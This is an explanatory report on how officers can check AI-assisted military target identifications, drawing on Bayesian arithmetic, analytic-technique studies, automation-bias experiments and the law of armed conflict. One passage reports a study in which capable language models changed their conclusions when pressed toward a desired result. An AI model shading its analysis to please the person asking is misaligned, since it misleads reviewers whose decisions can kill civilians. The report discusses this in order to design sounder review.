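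The enemy may have painted the lines as a disguise. If one military site in ten has them, a civilian building is only five times as likely as a military site to have them, and the probability that this site is military is 44 percent. Any factor above four makes a civilian building more likely than a military site, so the label can no longer support a strike, and the reviewer doesn't need to settle which factor is right.

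Analysts can learn this kind of arithmetic quickly. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested 43 analysts on comparable problems before and just after a brief lesson, which used diagrams that count cases, much like the 100 buildings. According to Karvetski and Mandel, 53 percent of the analysts consistently chose the answer they had rated as more probable when tested before the lesson, and 83 percent did so afterwards. The experiment measured the consistency of their judgments right after the lesson, so it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist during a busy shift.

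### When sources contradict each other

Many programs combine scores by averaging them. If a database match gives a 95 percent chance that a site is military and an image classifier gives 5 percent, the average is 50. The average is also 50 if neither system has any information about the site and each gives 50 percent. An officer who sees only "50%" can't tell which has happened. If the sources conflict, one is badly wrong or out of date, and somebody should find out which. If both lack information, the unit needs to collect more intelligence.

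Bayes' rule has the same weakness if the screen shows only the result, because a factor of 20 for a military site and a factor of 20 against it cancel out. The simplest remedy is to show the evidence on each side separately, with its dates. The dates sometimes resolve the conflict, since a record from 2015 and an image from this week may both be correct if the building changed hands in between.

A fusion system can also calculate how much its sources disagree. In a method called Dempster–Shafer theory, after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, each source divides its belief among the possible answers and may leave part of it uncommitted. The conflict between two sources is

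K = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), summed over every pair of answers A and B that cannot both be true

where m₁ and m₂ are the beliefs of the two sources. Suppose the database commits 0.9 to "military" and the image commits 0.9 to "civilian", with 0.1 uncommitted in each. K is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Two sources that know nothing leave everything uncommitted, and K is zero.

The standard way of combining such beliefs discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, which can give absurd answers. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed this out in 1979 with a medical example, adapted here to sensors. One sensor gives 99 percent to "launcher" and 1 percent to "fuel tanker". Another gives 99 percent to "bus" and 1 percent to "fuel tanker". The only answer both allow is "fuel tanker", so the combined output is "fuel tanker" with 100 percent certainty. K is 0.9999, so displaying it would warn the reviewer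 to ignore the answer.

A unit could set a limit on K above which the software abstains and sends the case to a person. This proposed limit would catch only open disagreement between reports. Three copies of one false report agree perfectly, so the reviewer still has to trace reports to their source.

### Techniques for testing a conclusion

Intelligence services also teach structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every explanation across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side, and rates in each cell how consistent the item is with the explanation. The analyst removes items that fit all the explanations equally well, because they don't help to distinguish between them. The analyst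 then counts only the inconsistent ratings and ranks the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies first. Finally, the analyst tests whether the result depends on one or two items and lists future signs that would change it.

For the suspected weapons store, the columns might be "weapons store", "school" and "empty warehouse". ACH usefully sets aside the two lorries because they fit all three. But ignoring all positive evidence can distort the ranking. Suppose four good items point to a weapons store and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. Nothing suggests an empty warehouse in particular, and one item mildly contradicts it, for a score of −1. ACH ranks the warehouse first. The method also ignores the starting odds, so it treats an explanation that is true of one building in 100 as equally likely at the outset as one that is true of half.

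In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes down everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold and asks what supports each statement. For the weapons store, the list would include "Nobody has changed the use of this building since 2015", with no evidence to support it. The technique suits AI outputs well because software does not display most of the assumptions behind them.

Devil's advocacy assigns one person to build the strongest case against the prevailing view. If analysts believe a building is a weapons store, the advocate would argue that it is a school and would have to say what evidence a school would produce. The role can become a formality that nobody takes seriously. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than someone assigned to disagree.

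### Whether the techniques help

For a long time, intelligence services adopted these techniques because they seemed sensible. The best test of ACH on working analysts is Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months of experience, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day of ACH training and had to use it, while the other could use any method. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and language. The right answer was the most probable tribe, which had a 46 percent chance by Bayes' rule.

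With ACH, 36 percent of the analysts chose that tribe, compared with 33 percent without it and the 25 percent expected from guessing. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a true difference of 25 points in either direction. The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group, a gap that could be due to chance.

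How the analysts worked is more informative than their scores. ACH improved some habits. Eighty percent of its users considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with 32 percent of the untrained analysts, and 60 percent tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with 4 percent. But only 12 percent used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52 percent of the untrained analysts. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the method's central rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, which weakens the common defence that ACH at least leaves a record for others to audit.

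A simple correction made afterwards improved accuracy more than the technique did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities just enough to make them add up to 100 percent, the average error fell by about a third.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the puzzle was too tidy. The analysts received all four explanations in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which would have been its main benefit at Minab. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a clean problem is unlikely to do better with missing and deceptive evidence. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but their experiment can't show whether it also holds for finding new explanations.

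Karvetski and Mandel tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with messier evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates from the general public six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included a background check worded as "likely" or "highly likely" and two informants graded A1, C3 or F3. The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the grades. People who used ACH did no better on any test than those who didn't. Both groups also revised their judgments less than their own figures implied they should. ACH users tended to count nearly uninformative evidence as support for whichever answer it mentioned. In a targeting cell, that would mean giving weight to an F3 informant's report simply because it mentions a barracks.

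Other experiments mostly agree. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. Another experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and a colleague is directly relevant to the three reports from one source. ACH users treated two facts that always occurred together as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The positive results are limited. A 2008 study by Paul Lehner and colleagues, with 24 participants across four conditions, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience.

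None of the experiments reviewed here found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made working analysts more accurate. Few published studies have tested the key assumptions check. The closest support for devil's advocacy comes from a 1984 laboratory study described by Dhami and colleagues. People who had to imagine how they would respond if the same evidence pointed the other way were less inclined to dismiss findings they disliked.

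Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The British defence intelligence handbook also departs from the method. It tells analysts to ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the explanation were true, which is the question Bayes' rule requires, but then has them add up scores from 0 to 4 instead of multiplying the likelihoods. A reviewer would probably do best to use the ACH table to lay out the alternatives, the handbook's question in each cell, and Bayes' rule to combine the answers, although nobody appears to have tested that combination.

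### Using AI to check the intelligence

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to Torpey, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions look for factors that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also summarising Bloomberg, reports that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. The software now helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, and the military draws on more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

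These functions would automate the search for disqualifying evidence, which software can run on every target on a list. But "some anomalies" is inadequate as a measure of performance because it omits how many bad records the software missed and how many good ones it wrongly flagged.

How useful a flag is depends on the share of false labels the software catches and the share of sound ones it flags by mistake. Suppose 60 of 1,000 listed sites have false labels, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the sound ones. Reviewers would then have 101 entries to examine, 54 false and 47 sound. Six false labels would remain among the other 899, which would be a large improvement. But if the software reads the same databases that produced the false labels, it may catch far fewer, and an entry without a flag would be almost as doubtful as before. Users at Central Command who already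 relied on Maven for this check now have more reason to trust an unflagged target. The command could measure both rates by planting false entries in a training copy of the database and counting how many false and sound entries the software flags.

Someone also has to update the original record with the finding. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from a target list in Maven and nobody changes the database entry, the school can reappear on the next list. The analyst's 2019 note failed in much the same way.

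Language models can also carry out the analytic techniques themselves, with uneven results. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, gave 15 models 988 cases from six fields, including accident investigations, company finances and computer failures. They removed the conclusions from expert documents and asked the models to propose explanations worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another AI model compared the results in pairs, and its ranking of the models very closely matched that of human experts on 1,500 comparisons.

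The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three strongest models without the techniques, fell the most. Ratings fell partly because working through the steps led models to discard explanations they should have kept. A model's strength barely predicted whether the techniques would help it, so a staff would have to test its own model, and test again after each update.

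The unaided results were more encouraging, with the three best models ranking above the explanations drawn from the experts' own documents. In accident investigation, the field most like target review, only one model did. The judges rated how well grounded and useful the explanations were, but did not establish which were true, and none of the cases came from military intelligence. Still, the results suggest that a language model could sensibly propose what else a building might be and leave someone who can check those possibilities to weigh them.

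The wording of a request may affect the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on artificial data with the right answer planted in it. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed towards a particular result. An officer who types "confirm that this site is military" may therefore get a worse check from a more capable model. A safer routine is to ask what the site is without mentioning the label, then ask separately for the best case that it is military and the best case that it is civilian. If the conclusion changes with the wording, the reviewer should give it no weight.

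Some tools do not ask the model for a verdict. *GroundWork* (2026) lets an analyst write two competing judgments and evaluate each against a collection of documents, and it displays the claims and the links between them. Its developers demonstrated it on scenarios, including one from intelligence, and collected expert feedback, but neither the demonstrations nor the feedback show whether analysts reach better conclusions with it. The layout does make it easier to see which document a claim depends on, so a reviewer can open that document and check its date.

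## Keeping the reviewer's judgment independent of the machine

A reviewer can date, trace and grade every item in a file and still accept a wrong label because it was on the screen first. This is automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as can happen to anyone who relies on Maven to flag outdated records. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

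Too much trust in a machine can kill people, and so can aversion to it. Trust in automated settings contributed to the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the American cruiser USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner as an example of aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgment. Training that only teaches reviewers to distrust the machine could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

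### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of bad cases, such as schools listed as barracks. Out of 1,000 bad cases, the first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 get through, or 1 percent of all bad cases. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same cases as the first, and misses 60 of the 100, the second review takes just as much time but catches only 40, and 6 percent of all bad cases get through.

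The unit has to give both reviewers the same cases with known answers and count how often they miss the same ones. Testing each reviewer alone will not show whether their errors overlap, because each misses 10 percent either way.

Reviewers share errors when the same machine output has influenced both of them, when the second has seen the first's answer, or when some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one bad case in six is so hard that any reviewer misses it 60 percent of the time, and nobody misses the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10 percent of bad cases, and both miss the same 6 percent, even if they work separately and never see the machine's output. Hiding the output can't help with these hard cases, so the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as a newer image or a search in the local language.

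### Experiments with aircraft and drone strikes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an adviser described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 percent of the time.

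When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little overrate it. About half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

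In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent, after adjustment for skill at the task, attitudes to AI and other differences.

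Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the gap. But the academy selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. They scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The analysis adjusts for the difference in skill but can't adjust for everything that distinguishes a cadet from a civilian student. Once the analysis separated the two groups, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

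The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably inflated, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone whose first answer was right, and who kept it when the algorithm agreed, therefore appears to count as having rejected correct advice. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so if all of these were real rejections, people would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten.

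People deferred much more in a harder task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 558 people played drone operators. Each participant saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children.

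When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. The robot disagreed at random and was right on only about 28 percent of those trials in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second, so the reversals lowered accuracy from 72 to 54 percent and from 65 to 41 percent. The second experiment's 41 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

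None of the participants came from a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. Participants also could not see the symbol again and had to rely on memory. An analyst who can reopen the image has a better basis for resisting the machine. But the experiment does resemble targeting in one respect, because nobody told participants whether their earlier decisions had been right.

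People do not defer to machines on every subject. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers, since people may not know what influenced them.

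### Accepting a language model's answers

A language model can also supply reasons for its answer, which may make people less inclined to work out their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles with tempting wrong answers, most of them with a chatbot available. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting one.

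In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71 percent when its answers were right and about 32 percent when they were wrong. They opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 80 percent of the time. Average confidence was 77 percent with the chatbot and 65 percent without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit, but when they rejected a wrong answer, they were much less likely to find the right one.

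Access to a model also discourages people from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that written sources rarely mention and a model that nearly always answered wrongly. Participants could decline any question. In the first experiment, they declined 36 percent of the time without AI and 6 percent of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

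The researchers selected questions that the model would fail, so these figures show what may happen when the evidence is inadequate and the machine answers anyway, not how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. For a reviewer with one old image of a building, "I cannot tell what this is" may be the correct finding, and it should lead to a request for a new image. A form with a box for that answer is useful but probably not enough, since these participants always had the option and almost stopped using it.

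### When people make the result worse

Deferring to the machine can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work. In such tasks, human review may lower accuracy.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

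The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining the two improved on both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and people aided by AI with 69 percent. On photographs of birds, the AI scored 73 percent, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. Face matching is closer to military identification than either of these tasks. In the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews, people with AI assistance never beat the AI alone.

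AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it is probably better than people at more tasks now, possibly including military planning. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force held DASH-3, a follow-up to the DASH-2 planning trial. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that AI tools from half a dozen companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of those plans were viable. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

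The comparison somewhat favours the machines because it sets the best tools against the typical human result. Breaking Defense reports only that "at least one" tool made fewer errors than the people did. The earlier trial is also a reason to read official summaries cautiously. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts a general's measured account of DASH-2 with an enthusiastic press release issued days before. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and it raises the question of what a reviewer should be allowed to do.

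Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 970 are sound. Reviewers catch half of the 30 bad ones but also reject 5 percent of the good ones, so they reject about 64 in all. If they replace these with their own plans, and 48 percent of those are sound, the total falls to about 952 sound plans, fewer than before the review. If they instead send the 64 back to the tool for new plans, and 97 percent of the replacements are sound, the total rises to about 983. The reviewers' error rates are invented, but the example suggests that where a machine is much better than people at producing plans, reviewers should be able to stop a plan without having to write its replacement.

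#### Rare and ambiguous cases

Average accuracy can hide failures on the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed military sites have become schools. A program that labels every site military is right 99 percent of the time but misses all ten schools. A reviewer who recognises eight of the schools but wrongly doubts 3 percent of the real military sites would save those eight schools, yet has a lower average accuracy, about 97 percent.

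Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis were too short to measure performance on such cases. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined them in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that the typical study was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice. A problem that occurs once in 100 cases would usually not appear in a session of that length.

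DASH-3 included unusual problems, such as investigating an anomalous electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea, but an overall score of 97 percent can't show how the tools did on those. The exercise also rated plans for hypothetical situations in which the organisers decided what was true, so it tested whether a plan would work if the intelligence was right. A plan for striking the building in Minab could have met that standard and would still have hit a school.

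Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give another reason to keep people involved. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters as lawful targets but miss something in the scene that raises doubts about attacking them. They argue that experienced people can notice such things without following a rule, and that AI systems cannot. The argument is philosophical, and the claim about AI systems is open to doubt, since a model that interprets video might also detect something its designers had not listed. Wood and Rebera also concede that a person "in the loop" may understand the system too poorly, or have too little time, to intervene.

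#### Using disagreement as a warning

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result if the unit treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. Suppose both label each site "military" or "civilian", the machine is right on 90 percent of sites and the reviewer on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 percent of sites. The machine is right in more than two-thirds of those cases, so letting the reviewer overrule it would lower accuracy. But if the unit collects new evidence whenever they disagree, and that evidence shows the correct label, the only errors left are the 2 percent of sites where both are wrong.

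This works only if the disagreements remain visible. If the reviewer sees the machine's answer and defers to it in two-thirds of disagreements, as participants did in Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, undetected errors rise from 2 percent to more than 7 percent. Collecting new evidence on a quarter of all sites would be expensive, so a unit would have to start with those in the top consequence tier.

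### How to protect the reviewer's independence

The most common suggestion is that reviewers should reach their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overtrust. Yet participants in their own study answered before hearing from the robot and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither can show whether answering first helped, and the value of doing so for military staff remains untested in this research.

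An early judgment is more useful if the reviewer can't erase it. The software should store the reviewer's first answer, including "cannot tell", before it reveals the machine's output. A reviewer who then changes their answer should add a second entry citing the evidence that led to the change. Berger and colleagues write that statistically combining independent human and machine judgments has a well-documented record of beating either alone. This supports keeping both answers rather than a single agreed one, which wouldn't show that they had differed.

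Holbrook and colleagues also suggest showing AI advice only on request. Marcoccia and colleagues' results offer little support for this. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 2 percent of the time when they could choose whether to see the advice, and 1 percent when it appeared automatically. These figures come from two separate experiments, but both are far below the 32 to 35 percent among people without AI.

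Hiding the score altogether from the second reviewer has a stronger basis. People who never saw the wrong advice in these experiments were more accurate than those who did. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also recovered some of their accuracy when the software withheld predictions it was likely to get wrong, although they missed more necessary treatments. Neither study examined a second reviewer checking a first, and neither used military staff. Withholding advice also removes the benefit of correct answers, which raised accuracy by 25 points in Shaw and Nave's chatbot study. The second reviewer should therefore see the machine's answer, but only after recording a judgment. Until then, the first reviewer's answer should stay hidden too, because it may repeat the machine's.

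A unit could also require the reviewer to write down the best reason against the recommendation before approving it. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest support comes from a review of automation bias research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. A written reason could do that if it must refer to something checkable, such as "the newest image is four years old and the site has a separate street entrance". If the form accepts "none identified", reviewers in a hurry will probably write that every time.

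Displaying the machine's uncertainty may do little to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing its confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. General warnings may also do little. The robot in the drone experiments introduced itself as fallible, and most participants still gave way to it. The most encouraging result comes from the cadets, who switched answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing (8.5 and 4.6 percent of trials). The comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. Because the researchers varied these descriptions at random, this is the one remedy here with direct experimental evidence from a military group. The descriptions concerned the adviser's general quality, though, so the result does not show that cadets would make good use of a confidence score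 that differed for each target.

Explanations of how the AI reached its answer also made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. Berger and colleagues separated studies that told participants the correct answer after each task from those that did not. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. An explanation may sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

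Shaw and Nave randomly assigned people to receive feedback together with a payment for each correct answer. People who received both rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who received neither. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the payment. Payment without feedback achieved less in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues. Even when people gained or lost ten cents per answer and got a reminder before every question, those with AI declined to answer only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those without it.

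For military staff, feedback would have to come mainly from training, because they may learn the truth about a target months later or never. Instructors could use old cases with established answers and tell trainees after each one whether they and the machine were right. The cases should include machine errors. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become less careful when a system is good, and planting errors in their normal work can test whether they have.

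If Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most easily swayed by it, a short introduction may do more harm than good. Comparing West Point cadets with civilians can't show how much training is enough, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. A better test would randomly assign serving analysts to either practice with feedback or an ordinary briefing, then give both groups cases in which the machine is sometimes wrong.

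Some of the data needed may already exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says researchers recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH-2. Outside such exercises, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official told the publication that, given the pace and urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

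## Deciding whether to strike, wait or collect more

After the review, a commander has a proposed target, a file of evidence and a list of the reviewers' doubts. The commander can approve the strike, reject the target, hold it, or order someone to collect more evidence. Most of the checks around this decision come from existing doctrine. No published doctrine appears to cover how a commander should treat a warning from AI software, so the steps for handling such warnings are proposals.

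### The checks before a strike

American forces choose and attack targets in a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop a list of targets, analysts compare the available weapons, the commander assigns forces, crews carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, writes that armed forces are adding AI particularly to the development of targets, the comparison of weapons and the attack itself. The main checks are these:

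| Check | Who does it | What goes in | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | The command's intelligence staff, with analysts from other agencies | Images, reports, their dates and the site's stated function | The evidence does not support the stated function |
| Target validation | The command's targeting staff and lawyers | The vetted file, the commander's objectives and the orders on when forces may fire | A strike would be unlawful or serve no objective |
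| No-strike check | Targeting staff | The list of protected places | The site is on the list |
| Collateral damage estimate | Analysts trained in the method | The weapon, nearby buildings and the people likely to be in them | Expected harm exceeds what this commander may accept |
| Legal advice | Military lawyers | All of the above | The lawyer advises that the strike would be unlawful |
| Positive identification | The crew or team controlling the weapon | A live view or the latest image | The team is not reasonably certain that the object is a lawful target |

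According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the main American manual, Joint Publication 3-60, requires current data and a review of all sources of intelligence, so officers can't simply accept a label from a database. This seems to conflict with the Los Angeles Times report that vetting is optional. The manual may require officers to verify a target but let a command skip formal vetting with other agencies. If so, a commander should ask whether a target marked "verified" on a form was also formally vetted, because the word could mean either.

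The no-strike list covers places that the law or the commander's orders protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A separate restricted list covers lawful targets that need special permission to strike, such as a bridge the army wants to use later. The legal website Lawfare argues that a force that fails to keep its no-strike list up to date could be violating the laws of war. Software can check a target against the list instantly, but it will find no match for a school that nobody has added to it, so the lack of a match is poor evidence that a site is military.

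A collateral damage estimate works through five questions. Can the unit identify the target? Are there civilians or protected buildings within the weapon's reach? Would another weapon or time of day reduce the harm? If not, how many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure? Is that number high enough that a more senior commander must decide? During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes that planners expected to kill about 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary. Dorsey cites this kind of limit, called a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, as an example of turning a legal judgment into a number. The cutoff determines only who must approve a strike. A strike below it can still be unlawful, because the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

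The estimate also depends on the target's label. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the school in Minab was an empty military building could honestly have expected little harm to civilians. Military lawyers advise at each level of American command, but a lawyer who read a file built on the outdated label would not have found the error. Several checks can all pass when they rely on the same false record, so the reviewer's search outside the file has to come first.

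Positive identification could catch such an error if someone can see the target. A drone crew, for example, may notice children in a yard. But a cruise missile flies to coordinates, so the people who fire it have to identify the building during planning, and their identification is only as recent as the last image.

NATO forces use much the same cycle, but no single government controls all the aircraft. Each country remains responsible for its own legal obligations and can appoint an officer, known as a red-card holder, who may refuse to let its forces attack a target that the NATO commander has approved. This officer is outside the chain of command that proposed the target, but is less likely to spot a false record if their country has no intelligence of its own on the site. If the officer refuses, the commander may still be able to give the mission to another country's aircraft.

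### What the law requires when there is doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also call off or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to places that normally have a civilian use, such as homes and schools. Under the same article, whether a target is military depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's use eleven years ago does not settle its status today.

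More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so the treaty bound none of the three main parties to the war of 2026. They still had to follow customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement from March 2026, applies the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks under customary law.

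Customary law may also include a presumption of civilian status, but this is more contested. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected such a presumption until July 2023, when it was revised to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain accepted the treaty's presumption but declared when ratifying the treaty in 1998 that article 50 applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. Britain also holds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

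The wording of the presumption matters less when a record is out of date, because a presumption helps only when someone has a doubt. An officer who sees "naval facility, 95 percent match" may have none. The main safeguard therefore has to be the duty to verify, which applies even when the officer feels sure.

Commanders may also know that a database is unreliable without knowing which entries are wrong. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's account in a Sky documentary. The analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went unreviewed for years and senior staff accepted this. Even if staff had followed these rules, nearly 10 percent of entries could be wrong by the end of a five-year interval,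 assuming that 2 percent of sites change use each year, as in the earlier example. A commander who knows this has a reason to doubt every old entry, but the law does not specify how high an error rate must be before it counts as doubt about one building. Commanders can avoid this problem by obtaining a new image of each site.

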